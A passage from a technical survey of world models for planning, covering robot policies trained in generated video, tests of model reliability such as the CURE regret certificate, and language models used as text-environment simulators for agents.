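The filter's drawbacks grew when Seo and colleagues used a measure of uncertainty that did not separate missing knowledge from randomness. The failure rate fell slightly further, from 20% to 18%, but the filter overrode 51% of actions, and 28% of attempts ran out of time. Only 54% succeeded safely, compared with 58% without any filter.

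They also tested the filter on a real robot arm playing Jenga, using a model trained on 720 recordings. When they replayed the actions from 50 attempts that had toppled the tower, the tower fell less often with the combined filter than with a filter for known failures alone.

### Training robot policies in imagined video

Two systems from 2026 apply similar restraints to policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Both train the policy inside a video-generating model and try to limit the effect of *hallucinations*, realistic videos of things that would not really happen.

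*WoVR* starts some rollouts just before the point where the robot tends to fail, such as the moment of grasping an object. As in MBPO, starting from a real state leaves less time for model errors to build up. The system also updates its model partway through. It first trains the model on 1,500 recordings of the original policy and improves the policy inside it. It then trains the model further on 1,000 recorded attempts by the improved policy.

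On LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks, policies that began with one demonstration per task improved from 41% to 70% success. Reinforcement learning without a world model reached 45% with the same 2,500 attempts. On real robots, success across three tasks rose from 51% to 80% with one arm and from 16% to 29% with a less precise arm.

Most of the gain did not depend on these two restraints. On two groups of LIBERO tasks, *WoVR* compared versions of the system:

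| Training | Average success |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 50.0% |
| World model trained on 2,500 recordings of the original policy | 77.5% |
| Updated world model, all rollouts from the start of the task | 79.7% |
| Updated world model, some rollouts from critical moments | 82.5% |

Updating the model on the new policy's behaviour gave a result 5 points higher than using the same amount of data from the old policy. Before the update, success in the imagined videos kept rising while real success lagged behind. This update requires new trials on the robot, so it isn't possible when the planner has only a fixed log.

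Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HaWMPO*, keep the video model fixed and reduce the reward for doubtful videos:

R̂ = (1 − αH)R.

H is a hallucination score between 0 and 1, and α sets the strength of the reduction. The network that computes H learned from comparisons between videos generated from recorded actions and the real camera footage. On 50 short human-labelled clips, the network ranked a hallucinated clip above a faithful one 94% of the time. A score based only on image quality did so 31% of the time, worse than chance, so a sharp picture is not evidence that the prediction is correct.

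Average success on three groups of LIBERO tasks was 63.7% with α = 0.3 and 60.9% without the score. Success rose by 8 points in one group and 2.6 in another. It fell by 2.4 points in the third, where a stronger reduction of α = 1 would have raised it by 2.2. The right strength therefore depends on the task, as it does for MOPO's penalty. Chen and colleagues note that too strong a reduction discards imperfect videos that are still useful.

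The formula can also reward predictability for its own sake. The training method compares rewards within a group of rollouts and divides the differences by the rewards' standard deviation. Suppose all eight rollouts in a group succeed, four with H = 0.1 and four with H = 0.3. Their rewards are 0.97 and 0.91. After the division, this small difference affects the policy as strongly as the difference between four successes and four failures would. The policy then learns to prefer actions whose videos look reliable, even though the other actions also succeeded.

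On a real humanoid robot, the policy trained with hallucination scores succeeded in 32 of 40 attempts, compared with 29 for a policy trained with WoVR and 27 for the original policy. The sample is too small to establish an improvement. The 95% confidence interval for the gain over the original policy runs from about −7 to 32 percentage points.

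## Testing a model before a planner relies on it

Developers usually judge whether a model is good enough for planning by its prediction error on held-out recordings or by how realistic its videos are. Neither score measures whether the model ranks actions correctly.

### Prediction error and planning success

Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) named this problem in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*. Training maximizes the likelihood of the recorded next states, while the planner maximizes reward. The likelihood is an average over the log, so each kind of transition counts in proportion to how often it was recorded, regardless of how much it matters for the task.

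Lambert and colleagues trained 1,000 models of a cart that balances a pole and 2,400 models of a simulated running robot, then planned with each one. Models that assigned a higher likelihood to expert recordings tended to earn more reward, with many exceptions. There was no clear trend between reward and the likelihood of data spread over all states and actions.

They also took a cart model that earned a reward of 176 and searched for changes to its last layer, which contains about 1% of its parameters, that would reduce the reward without reducing the likelihood. The reward fell to 98, while the likelihood improved slightly. They built this model deliberately, so the result doesn't show how often ordinary training produces such models, but it does prove that a good validation score can't rule them out.

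The problem is smaller in classical system identification, where engineers design the inputs to cover the whole range of states and actions. In reinforcement learning, most recordings follow paths towards the goal. Lambert and colleagues suggest giving more weight to training examples near the best trajectory, which helped when the training set was small. But the weighting requires knowing the best trajectory in advance, and models trained only on examples very close to it did worse because a real run never follows it exactly.

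Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *stable-worldmodel*, tested whether prediction error shows which plans will fail. They used the task with the T-shaped block and four sets of 256 trajectories, each less familiar than the last:

1. expert recordings from the training data
2. held-out expert recordings
3. recordings of random actions
4. recordings of random actions with changed colours, shapes, sizes and backgrounds

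For both models they examined, prediction error rose from set to set, but within each set the errors for successful and failed plans largely overlapped. A high error therefore indicated unfamiliar conditions but was of little use in predicting whether a particular plan would work. Prediction error was also a poor guide to planning in Wang's obstacle test.

Small changes could make a plan fail. One model, LeWM, succeeded in 94% of attempts when the start and goal came from expert recordings and in 51% when they came from random ones. Changing the background colour as well lowered its success rate to 6%. Another model, PLDM, also succeeded in 51% of attempts on the random recordings. Its success rate was 52% when the pusher had a different shape but only 8% when the pusher had a different colour. Developers therefore have to test each kind of change separately.

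### Realistic video and correct outcomes

*WorldArena* (Shang, Li and colleagues, 2026) combined 16 measures of video quality into one score and applied it to 14 world models. The score correlated at 0.83 with human ratings, but at only 0.36 with success when the models planned a robot's actions. The second figure is imprecise because the paper tested only six models as planners, on two tasks.

In *World-in-World* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), agents used world models to choose actions in four kinds of task. Their success depended more on how well the model followed the commanded actions than on its visual quality. In *WanderBench* (2026), visual quality was negatively correlated with how well models followed camera commands across eight models, and the model that followed the commands best had the lowest visual quality. Ranking models by visual quality alone would therefore favour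 those that move the camera less than they should.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *GroundedDream*, attribute part of the problem to training on pixels, which gives every part of the image the same weight, although the few pixels where a gripper touches an object may decide whether the grasp succeeds. To measure what matters for planning, they gave each model the actions from 284 successful and 216 failed attempts. A separate network then scored the predicted videos, and the AUC measures how often it scored a successful attempt above a failed one.

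Self Forcing made the images much more realistic (a standard measure of their difference from real images fell from 20.2 to 10.5), but the AUC fell slightly, from 0.71 to 0.70. Liu and colleagues' method raised it to 0.85. They train a critic network to distinguish predicted videos from recordings of what the same actions really did, and they train the world model to reduce the difference. The critic compares motion-related features rather than pixels. Without the critic, the AUC still reached 0.79, so more than half of the gain came from training on the policy's own attempts, including failures, and on the model's own predictions.

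### Comparing policies inside and outside the model

A more direct test runs several policies in both the model and the real environment and compares their success rates. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) defines the main goal of this test as agreement with real outcomes, especially in how the policies rank. Researchers usually measure this agreement with a correlation, but reversing two nearly equal policies can lower a correlation almost as much as reversing two that perform very differently.

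*DexTouch-WM* (2026) uses the *mean maximum rank violation*, which accounts for the size of ranking mistakes. For each policy, it finds the other policies that the model ranks in the wrong order relative to that policy, and takes the largest real difference in success rate between that policy and any of them. It then averages these differences over all policies. Suppose three policies really succeed 80%, 70% and 30% of the time. If the model reverses the first two, the violations are 10, 10 and 0 percentage points, and the average is 6.7. If it reverses the last two, the violations are 0, 40 and 40, and the average is 26.7.

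Some recent models do very well on such tests. *PrimeSim* (2026) ranked eight policies in the same order as a standard simulator. The policies' success rates ranged from 29% to 85%, and the model's estimates were off by 2.8 points on average. A comparison model had a correlation of 0.91 but underestimated the three best policies' success rates by 12 to 18 points, which makes it a poor tool for choosing the best policy.

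*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026), whose model also learned from failures, reports a correlation of 0.98 between predicted and real success rates for six policies over 90 sessions each. The model received the actions each policy had taken on the real robot. This is an easier test than letting the policy react to predicted images, because the recorded actions already include the policy's reactions to what really happened.

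World models often overestimate how well weak policies perform. Their training data consist mainly of successful demonstrations, so the videos they generate may show a task being completed even after the robot has made a mistake. Both policy evaluators that Shang and colleagues tested overestimated success. In *DreamTrue* (2026), baseline models showed failed grasps as successes, and the overestimate was largest where real success was low. The baselines' estimates of success rates were off by an average of 12.9 points, compared with 7.1 for a model given extra training to make its videos follow the actions.

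Liu and colleagues found the same pattern and tested what happened when a bowl started outside the range of positions in the training data. They kept the policy fixed and ran it from 25 starting positions of each kind:

| Task and bowl position | Success in the simulator | Estimate before alignment with the critic | Estimate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| First task, familiar | 68% | 60% | 64% |
| First task, shifted | 0% | 36% | 4% |
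| Second task, familiar | 84% | 100% | 92% |
| Second task, shifted | 68% | 88% | 76% |

Before alignment, the model's estimate for the first task was slightly too low at familiar positions but far too high at shifted ones. A test at familiar positions would not have revealed the overestimate. On four real-robot tasks, policies trained in the aligned model succeeded in 51% of 200 attempts, compared with 39% for policies trained in the unaligned model and 31% for the original policy.

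A robot policy's exact success rate is harder to predict than its rank among other policies. *ViTacWorld* (2026) compared 600 real attempts by a robot with touch sensors to attempts simulated by a world model. The real and simulated success rates had a rank correlation of 0.79 but differed by 12 percentage points on average. The ranking can also depend on how developers run the model. In *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026), some models reversed the real order of two robot policies when they generated video in only two sampling steps, which saves computation.

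When used to test a model for planning, policy comparisons require trials outside the model and cover only the policies in those trials. A planner may consider actions that none of those policies would take.

### A regret bound for a single decision

*Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues, 2026) proposes CURE, a test that uses only the training data to estimate whether the data support a planner's choice and, if not, which remedy to try. The planner sees a scene, chooses one action from a fixed set, and carries it out for the whole video.

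Let μ(a) be the real expected utility of action a, û(a) the model's prediction, and δ(a) = μ(a) − û(a) the error. For a planner that chooses actions with probabilities π(a), and any alternative policy with probabilities b(a), the real gain is

μ_π − μ_b = û_π − û_b + Σ[π(a) − b(a)]δ(a),

where the subscripts denote averages under each policy. The last sum is the danger, because it can cancel the predicted gain. To bound it, divide each policy's probabilities by those of the behaviour policy. This gives the density ratios α_π and α_b, which have the same form as the ratios in a concentrability coefficient. The sum is then an average over the log of (α_π − α_b)δ, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality its size is at most

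ε‖α_π − α_b‖.

Here ‖·‖ is the root mean square over the log, and ε is the root mean square of the error. Kim and colleagues subtract each scene's average error over the actions before calculating ε, because that average cannot change which action the planner chooses.

If the alternative is the optimal policy π*, which always takes the best action a*, the result is a bound on regret:

regret ≤ ε‖α_π* − α_π‖ + E[û(a*) − û_π].

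The second term is the predicted value that the planner gives up. It cannot be positive if the planner takes the action with the highest predicted value. Kim and colleagues mainly use a planner that also stays close to the behaviour policy, so this term can be positive.

### The certificate, worked for one scene

Nobody can calculate the regret bound without knowing the optimal policy. Kim and colleagues therefore compare the planner with each fixed action b in turn and calculate a certificate:

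Cert_b = (predicted gain over b) − ε‖α_b − α_π‖.

If the certificate is positive, the planner should beat b even after allowing for model error and sparse data. A model passes if the certificate is above −τ for every action, where τ is the loss the developers will tolerate. The same formula works for a single scene.

Suppose that a scene has two actions. The planner always chooses the first, which has a predicted gain of 0.3 over the second, and the model's error ε is 0.05. Let p be the share of the log in which the behaviour policy took the first action in such scenes. The planner's density ratio is 1/p for the first action and 0 for the second. For the alternative, the ratios are 0 and 1/(1 − p). The distance between them is therefore

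√(p × 1/p² + (1 − p) × 1/(1 − p)²) = √(1/p + 1/(1 − p)).

| Share of the log with the chosen action | Distance | Deduction | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 14.2 | 0.71 | −0.41 |
| 5% | 4.6 | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| 25% | 2.3 | 0.12 | 0.18 |

With a tolerance of zero, the decision fails when the action makes up 0.5% of the log and passes when it makes up 25%, with the threshold at about 2.9%. The deduction is large for rare actions because an average error barely reflects the model's errors on them. For example, a model that is exactly right about the common action and wrong by 0.7 about one that makes up 0.5% of the log has a root-mean-square error of only 0.05.

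A planner can pass the test without being nearly optimal. Suppose that pushing left is correct in half of all scenes and pushing right is correct in the other half, and that a correct push has a utility of 1 and an incorrect one 0. Each fixed action then earns 0.5 on average. A planner that chooses correctly 70% of the time beats both by 0.2 and could pass, although its regret is 0.3. The version for single scenes avoids this problem, but its guarantee covers only alternatives whose density ratio is below a chosen limit M, so it doesn't rule out a much better action that is missing from the log.

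The certificate also relies on estimates. Kim and colleagues estimate the behaviour policy from the log and the model's error from held-out clips, which contain few examples of rare actions. If they underestimate the error for those actions, a bad decision can pass. They also assume that the log includes every cause that affected both the action and the outcome, so the certificate would not apply to the driving log without hazards.

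Finally, the method covers only one action per scene. If a plan had ten separate choices, each of which the behaviour policy makes 25% of the time, the whole sequence would appear about once in a million recordings. With the same error of 0.05, the deduction would be about 51.

### Certified decisions in practice

Kim and colleagues tested CURE on a kicked ball in wind, two simulated robot-arm tasks, and block pushing in simulation and on real video. They controlled coverage by having the behaviour policy depart from its default action in 0.5% of clips for low support, 5% for partial support and 25% for high support. They scaled regret so that the best available action scores 0 and a random one scores 1 on average.

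In simulated block pushing, 22% of decisions passed. Their average regret was 0.06, compared with 0.38 for the others. The top 22% of decisions by video quality, using a common measure of pixel accuracy, had a regret of 0.49, worse than the 0.26 for the rest.

Part of the certificate's advantage comes from distinguishing well-covered datasets from poorly covered ones. It passed 37% of decisions at high support but only 4% at low support. It also helps distinguish between decisions by the same model, where its correlation with regret was −0.40, compared with −0.67 overall. However, the test is strict and withheld approval from most decisions even at high support.

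### Reweighting, more rollouts or new data

When a model fails, CURE applies one of three remedies. The first is to reweight the training data so that rare actions count for more. Each weight approximates an action's probability under a policy that chooses all actions equally often, divided by its probability under the behaviour policy. With two actions, an action that makes up 0.5% of the log gets a weight of 0.5/0.005 = 100. Kim, Zhu and colleagues (2026) developed this method in *Automatic, Debiased, and Invariant Counterfactual Generation under General Interventions*. Their loss combines the weights with a separate model of the outcome. The resulting error term is the product of the errors in the weights and the outcome model, so accuracy in one can compensate for inaccuracy in the other. The method requires some recordings of every action of interest, because weighting cannot replace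 missing data. A variant shifts the weights towards the actions that the planner would choose.

In simulated block pushing at partial support, reweighting reduced regret from 0.25 to 0.17, and the variant reduced it to 0.14. At low support, all three models had a regret of about 0.72. In the ball task, reweighting helped even at low support, but in one robot-arm task it increased regret because large weights make training noisier. CURE therefore keeps whichever certified model has the largest margin.

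The second remedy is more computation. CURE looks for actions whose predicted utilities are within 2ε of the best. If the log supports these actions well enough, it doubles the number of rollouts for each one and the total number of candidate actions. More rollouts average out the randomness in a model's predictions but don't correct its systematic errors. At partial support, considering 128 candidates instead of 16 cut regret from 0.39 to 0.18 for the model weighted towards the planner's choices, and from 0.45 to 0.30 for the standard model. At low support, the standard model's regret went from 0.75 to 0.77.

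The third remedy is new data. CURE calculates how many clips each action lacks:

n × [1/(|B|M) − π̂_b(a)], or zero if this is negative,

where n is the number of clips, |B| the number of actions, and π̂_b(a) the estimated share of action a. With 10,000 clips, ten actions and M = 20, the required share is 0.5%. An action with a share of 0.1% then lacks 40 clips. CURE collects clips in proportion to these shortages.

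At low support, 300 new clips reduced regret in simulated block pushing from 0.73 to 0.29. Kim and colleagues also compared ways of choosing the clips:

| How the 300 clips were chosen | Regret afterwards |
|---|---|
| CURE's shortages | 0.30 |
| Equally from all actions | 0.31 |
| The action the model ranked best | 0.34 |
| Where the model was most uncertain | 0.38 |
| More from the same behaviour policy | 0.38 |
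| Sampled from a planner that stays close to that policy | 0.41 |

CURE's rule was barely better than equal sampling here, because almost every action lacked data. Its advantage was clearer when the clips had to be shared among datasets with different levels of support. There, it reduced regret to 0.13 with 600 clips, while an even split needed 900.

### Comparison with other cautious rules

CURE is related to *safe policy improvement*, which accepts a new policy only if the data show that it is unlikely to do worse than an existing baseline policy. In 2015, Philip Thomas and colleagues proposed a version that requires a statistical lower bound on the new policy's return to exceed the baseline's performance. *Baseline bootstrapping*, which Romain Laroche and colleagues introduced in 2019, decides separately for each action. If the log contains too few examples of an action, the new policy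 takes it as often as the baseline would and optimizes only the remaining choices. This prevents poorly supported changes, but it also keeps the baseline's behavior wherever data are scarce.

Kim and colleagues compared such rules on four tasks, using the same training data for them as for CURE, including the new clips at low support. The ensemble in the table applies a form of pessimism by scoring each action with a lower bound from ten world models.

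| Method | Regret at low support | Partial | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline bootstrapping | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.49 |
| Worst imagined rollout | 0.46 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| Ten-model ensemble | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| CURE, same number of rollouts | 0.39 | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| CURE, with extra rollouts | 0.39 | 0.18 | 0.11 |

The ensemble came close, especially at high support, where the difference was 0.006 with the same number of rollouts per action. But it had to run ten models instead of one. Developers could use both, because the ensemble changes how the planner scores actions, while CURE changes the model and its data.

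## What language models used as simulators have seen

CURE's certificate depends on how often each action appears in the log. When a language model serves as the world model, nobody can count this across all of its training data, because developers rarely publish the pretraining data and text seldom describes the same state in the same words twice.

### Prompting, fine-tuning and the missing count

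A text world model receives the history of observations and actions, ending with a proposed action, and writes the next observation. Many of these models also predict whether the task is now complete. Developers can build a world model by prompting a general language model, fine-tuning it (training it further) on recorded transitions, or having it write a program that simulates the environment, according to the survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026).

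The recordings used for fine-tuning are an ordinary log, and developers know which agent produced them. Pretraining adds an unknown amount of further knowledge, most of it general. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) gives an example from a simulated kitchen. Asked what an agent would see at a countertop, a model predicted a knife, a spoon, a bowl, a bottle and a fork, on the grounds that countertops usually hold kitchen items. The countertop actually held 12 objects, including two forks and a spoon but no bowl, which the model could not have learned from general text about kitchens.

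Even with a complete list of the training data, coverage would be hard to define. An agent in a text environment usually sees only part of the state, so a concentrability coefficient would have to compare whole histories. Almost every history of ten steps is new, which makes the coefficient infinite for nearly any new agent. Many of these histories differ from recorded ones only in ways that don't affect what happens next. To treat them as the same, a developer would need to know which differences matter, which is part of what the model is supposed to learn. This helps explain why research on language-model agents has no settled formula for coverage.

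### Next-state accuracy in five environments

Li and colleagues, whose agents checked purchases in a simulated shop, measured how well language models predict five text environments. For four of them, they recorded GPT-4o acting in them, including its failed attempts. They collected 70,000 trajectories for the shop and 40,000 for each of the other three. The fifth, StableToolBench, consists of 160,000 single requests to online tools. The table shows how often predictions exactly matched the real responses.

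| Environment | What the agent does | Claude Sonnet 4.5, no examples | Claude Sonnet 4.5, three examples | Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | Household chores | 65% | 77% | 99.9% |
| SciWorld | Simple science experiments | 57% | 73% | 98.6% |
| TextWorld | Text adventures | 18% | 49% | 70.6% |
| WebShop | Online shopping | 59% | 57% | 79.1% |
| StableToolBench | Requests to online tools | 0% | 0% | 48.9% |

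A small fine-tuned model was far more accurate than a much stronger prompted model. Part of the difference comes from phrasing, because under exact-match scoring a prediction is correct only if it uses the environment's own words. Giving Claude three examples nearly tripled its score in TextWorld, probably more because it picked up the game's style than because it learned how doors and keys work.

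The knowledge missing in StableToolBench is different, because each new tool or bank is a separate fact. When asked for the codes of Japanese banks, the fine-tuned model returned a correctly formatted list of four invented banks with codes such as 01234567. Its accuracy on StableToolBench was still rising at 160,000 examples, while accuracy in ALFWorld, SciWorld and TextWorld, which are governed by a few rules, levelled off at about 20,000 trajectories.

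### Replaying plans in the real environment

To test longer rollouts, Li and colleagues let agents attempt tasks inside the fine-tuned model, then replayed the same actions in the real environment. The *consistency ratio* is the success rate of the replayed actions divided by the agent's success rate when acting directly in the real environment. Across seven agents, the ratio was 0.96 in ALFWorld, 0.92 in TextWorld, 0.91 in SciWorld and 0.67 in WebShop.

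One-step accuracy did not predict this order. If every mismatch in TextWorld ruined a plan, only 3% of ten-step plans would work (0.706¹⁰). Most worked, because many mismatches were different descriptions of the same situation. WebShop had a higher one-step accuracy than TextWorld but a lower ratio, because a single wrong page of search results can ruin a purchase.

The environments also differed in the information the model was given. In ALFWorld and SciWorld, its prompt fully described the starting state, including the contents of closed cupboards, while in WebShop it had no catalogue to consult. The full description probably also helped the ALFWorld model keep its success rates close to the real ones in new layouts and room types.

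When Li and colleagues started the WebShop rollouts from real search results, GPT-4o's ratio rose from 0.56 to nearly 1. They attribute the earlier errors to the variety of search results. The site follows regular rules, such as opening a product's page when the agent clicks on it, and the recordings contain thousands of examples of each. But the products and prices that a new query returns depend on the catalogue. If the model invents a product and the agent clicks on it, the replay fails because the real page has no such link. Given a real results page, the model can mostly rely on the rules. A planner can safely run a search to get this page because searching changes nothing in the shop, but it can't safely try an irreversible action to see the result.

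An average ratio can hide disagreement about individual tasks. In *Beyond State Consistency*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the same kind of model with an agent based on Qwen3-8B. The agent solved 29 of 200 tasks in the real shop. Its replayed actions solved 24, for a ratio of 0.83, but only ten of these were among the original 29. The model was much better at estimating how often this agent would succeed than at identifying which tasks it would solve.

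### Four agents instead of one

Li and colleagues noticed that the ratio was often low for weak agents, and suggested that these agents take actions GPT-4o rarely takes. To test whether more varied trajectories would help, they trained two models of SciWorld, one on 4,000 GPT-4o trajectories and the other on 1,000 trajectories from each of four agents.

| Agent | In the mixed data | Real success | Replayed success, GPT-4o data | Replayed success, mixed data |
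|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | Yes | 24.0% | 18.0% | 18.0% |
| GPT-4o | Yes | 35.0% | 26.7% | 26.7% |
| GPT-5 | Yes | 68.2% | 59.5% | 60.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Yes | 66.0% | 57.4% | 49.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | No | 12.6% | 6.2% | 10.3% |
| GPT-4-turbo | No | 36.8% | 39.0% | 42.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | No | 43.4% | 36.4% | 36.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | No | 56.0% | 51.8% | 45.6% |

Li and colleagues emphasize the result for GPT-4o-mini, whose consistency ratio rose from 0.49 to 0.81. Its replayed success rates correspond to about 12 and 20 successes in 195 tasks. Because this agent also seldom succeeds in the real environment, each additional replayed success adds 0.04 to its ratio. If the two sets of attempts were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the increase in replayed success would be about −1 to 10 percentage points.

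For the four unseen agents together, replayed success barely changed, rising from 33.3% to 33.7%, or about three more successes in 780 attempts. Their average ratio rose from 0.83 to 0.91, but this average gives each agent equal weight, so GPT-4o-mini's few successes count as much as Gemini's many. Dividing average replayed success by average real success gives 0.90 and 0.91. Gemini did worse with the mixed data, and so did Claude, even though a quarter of those data came from Claude.

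Adding more GPT-4o trajectories did not change the average much either. The main SciWorld model, trained on 40,000 of them, had a replayed success of 34.4% for the same four unseen agents. GPT-4o-mini's ratio with that model was 0.70, so for this one agent, more varied data may have helped more than a tenfold increase in the amount of data.

The mixed data had a larger effect on agents' success rates inside the model. For unseen agents, the average rose from 25.9% to 43.5%, compared with a real rate of 37.2%. The typical error in an agent's estimated success rate fell from 11 to 6 percentage points, which is useful for comparing agents. But only 33.7% of the replays succeeded, so at least about a tenth of all attempts must have succeeded in the model trained on mixed data and failed in reality, and a planner tends to select such attempts.

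Huang and colleagues found many more of these false successes with weak agents, using a TextWorld model trained on GPT-4o's recordings. An agent with 0.6 billion parameters appeared to solve 85 of 200 tasks in the model but really solved none of those 85. An agent with 1.7 billion parameters had 69 false successes. GPT-5 could not have had any, because it really solved all 200 tasks. Some of the difference between agents therefore arises because weak agents fail more often, which leaves more failures that the model can wrongly count as successes.

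Missing data were only one cause. Huang and colleagues trained the model further on examples from the same recordings, with a different objective, which rewarded it when a reference agent was as likely to take the recorded next action after the predicted text as after the real text. Under this objective, a prediction that leaves out the one product the agent needs scores badly, even if every other word is right. False successes fell from 85 to 19 for the smaller agent and from 69 to 34 for the larger one.

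### Taxi routes with and without wrong turns

The effect of the recorded behaviour is easier to see in a simpler environment with a known map. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on routes through Manhattan. Each training sequence gives an origin, a destination and a list of turns such as "north" or "southeast". The sequences form three sets: shortest paths, shortest paths on maps with slightly altered distances, and random walks.

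All three models almost always predicted a legal next turn. Vafa and colleagues then tested whether the models could tell two situations apart by the routes possible from each. They also forced detours by replacing some of a model's turns with random legal ones. The last four columns show how many of the resulting routes were valid.

| Training routes | Sequences | Distinguishing continuations recognized | No detours | Detour at 1% of turns | 10% | 75% |
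|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 2.9 million | 20% | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Altered shortest paths | 31 million | 24% | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 91 million | 100% | 99% | 99% | 100% | 74% |

The shortest paths average about 38 turns, so with a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, about 68% of routes have no detour. Since 69% were valid, a single detour usually seems to have been enough to make the shortest-path model fail. Its training data contain no driver who has just taken a wrong turn, just as a competent controller's log contains few large deviations.

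The random-walk model had more data and was much larger than the shortest-path model (1.5 billion parameters against 89 million), but size alone is unlikely to explain why it handled detours better. The model trained on altered shortest paths was as large as the random-walk model and had ten times as many sequences as the shortest-path model, but handled detours no better than the shortest-path model. Vafa and colleagues found the same pattern in the board game Othello. A model trained on synthetic games played almost perfectly legal games despite forced moves, whereas one trained on championship games failed immediately.

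In half of the situations tested, even the random-walk model allowed different continuations after two routes to the same place. Vafa and colleagues reconstructed a map from its outputs, found physically impossible streets in it, and concluded that the model had not learned the real map.

*World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) looked inside the network and concluded instead that the model trained on random walks had learned an accurate map but sometimes failed to track the taxi's location on it. From this model's internal activity, the researchers could identify the taxi's current location with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections, compared with 12.7% of intersections for the model trained on shortest paths and 17.1% for the one trained on altered shortest paths. When they edited the encoded position, the random-walk model usually chose the right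 turn for the new position.

This happened mostly on long trips whose goal was still far away. The typical random walk in the training data starts nine moves from its goal, while the typical test route starts 32 moves away. States at least 60 moves into a trip and at least 20 moves from the goal make up 0.1% of the training distribution but 5.4% of the test distribution, so the concentrability coefficient is at least 54, even though the random walks cover the streets well. When Beckmann and colleagues artificially strengthened the signal for the correct position, the share of test routes without an illegal move rose from 91.5% to 97.3%.

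The training objective matters too. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) used the same random walks but also trained the network to predict its own next internal state. The reconstructed map was more consistent and the model handled detours better. But Beckmann and colleagues compared data, network size and objectives, and found that the choice of data mattered most.

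### What takes the place of excitation

Recordings of experts don't show which actions are impossible and which are only unwise, because experts take neither. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) point out that a chess model trained to predict the next move in good games is not taught to distinguish an illegal move from a legal blunder. They trained models on good games and on random ones, then searched for sequences of legal moves that would lead a model to reply with an illegal one. They found such sequences for every model, although some datasets and training methods made them much harder to find.

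In text environments, failed actions supply part of the missing information. In one ALFWorld rollout, GPT-4o entered "Take pillow 1" and the world model correctly predicted that nothing would happen, because the game requires the command to include the pillow's location. A model trained only on accepted commands might have predicted that the agent would get the pillow. *Steering Black-Box Large Language Model Agents with Pitfall Anticipation World Model* (2026) keeps failed trajectories for this reason. *World Models Dream of Success* (2026) likewise adds failures to the training data for robot models that show failed attempts as successes.

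Accidental failures cover only the mistakes that the recorded agent tends to make. Developers can also add unusual actions deliberately, as control engineers add a random test signal to a cart's motor. *How To Train Your World Model* (2026) does this by changing the agent's instruction at randomly chosen steps to ask for creative and varied actions. Unlike the motor signal, these actions still depend on the text the agent has just received and on what a language model tends to produce when asked to be creative, so some possible actions may never appear.

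*Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) comes closer to a true test signal. At each of 14,506 expert steps in SciWorld, it adds three other actions drawn at random from those permitted. This adds about 43,500 transitions and shows the model several outcomes from the same state, as Pandya's branches did for the block. The method requires an environment that can return to each recorded state, which a live website usually can't. The added actions also last only one step, so they show little of what happens after several mistakes in a row.

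Longer sequences of random actions can revisit old states instead of reaching new ones. In *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*, Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026) fine-tuned language models on plans for tasks such as stacking blocks. Random plans often undid their own steps, for example by picking up a block and putting it down again. The number of different states was 80% of the plan's length in the median plan and 40% in the worst. The researchers therefore also generated random plans that never return to an earlier state. Models trained on data that covered more states generally learned the rules better than those trained on optimal plans.

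Random actions can also miss the states that matter for a task. In the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?* (2025) trained agents to predict the results of moves before teaching them to solve puzzles. Agents trained on uniformly random moves did much worse at the puzzles than those trained on their own attempts. The random version also replaced the agent's reasoning with one fixed sentence, so the moves may not explain the whole difference. Still, random moves rarely get far in a puzzle that requires several steps, so they give a model few examples of the later ones.

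Recording many different agents avoids some of these problems, because each pursues the task but makes its own mistakes. *Masked Diffusion Language Models are Strong and Steerable Text-Based World Models* (2026) uses 239,403 trajectories from nine environments and twelve families of models. Predictions still became less accurate in long rollouts, with the share that passed a check of the state falling from 96.8% in the first five steps to 91.7% after step 25. The paper does not compare this dataset with an equally large one from a single agent, so it does not show how much the variety of agents contributed.

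When other people or agents also act, the recordings need to show them behaving in varied ways too. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026) tested language models as simulators of settings such as the board game Diplomacy, in which seven players move at the same time. The models misjudged the effects of actions that nobody had taken, and plans looked more successful inside a model than they were in the game. Fine-tuned models made far fewer errors about untaken actions when they received the other players' moves, but a planner usually has to choose before it knows those moves.

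## How language-model agents use their own predictions

A text simulator is useful to an agent only if it leads to better choices. Many agents have no separate simulator and use one language model to propose actions, predict their results and judge which result is best. The predictions may then add no information that the model's judgements don't already reflect.

### The lookahead loop

Two systems for browsing the web established the usual procedure. One is WebDreamer, from *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (2024), and the other is the world-model-augmented (WMA) agent, from *Web Agents with World Models* (2024). Both repeat four steps:

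1. The agent proposes several actions.
2. A world model predicts in text what would follow each action.
3. A scorer rates how much each predicted result would help with the task.
4. The agent takes the action with the highest rating, observes the real page, and starts again.

The alternative to predicting the outcome of each action is to try it on the real website and go back if it fails. *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* points out that many web actions are irreversible, and *Web Agents with World Models* gives the example of an agent that repeatedly buys a non-refundable flight ticket.

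WebDreamer can use one prompted language model for every role. The WMA agent instead has a world model trained on records of a web agent's interactions. This model describes what an action changes rather than the whole next page.

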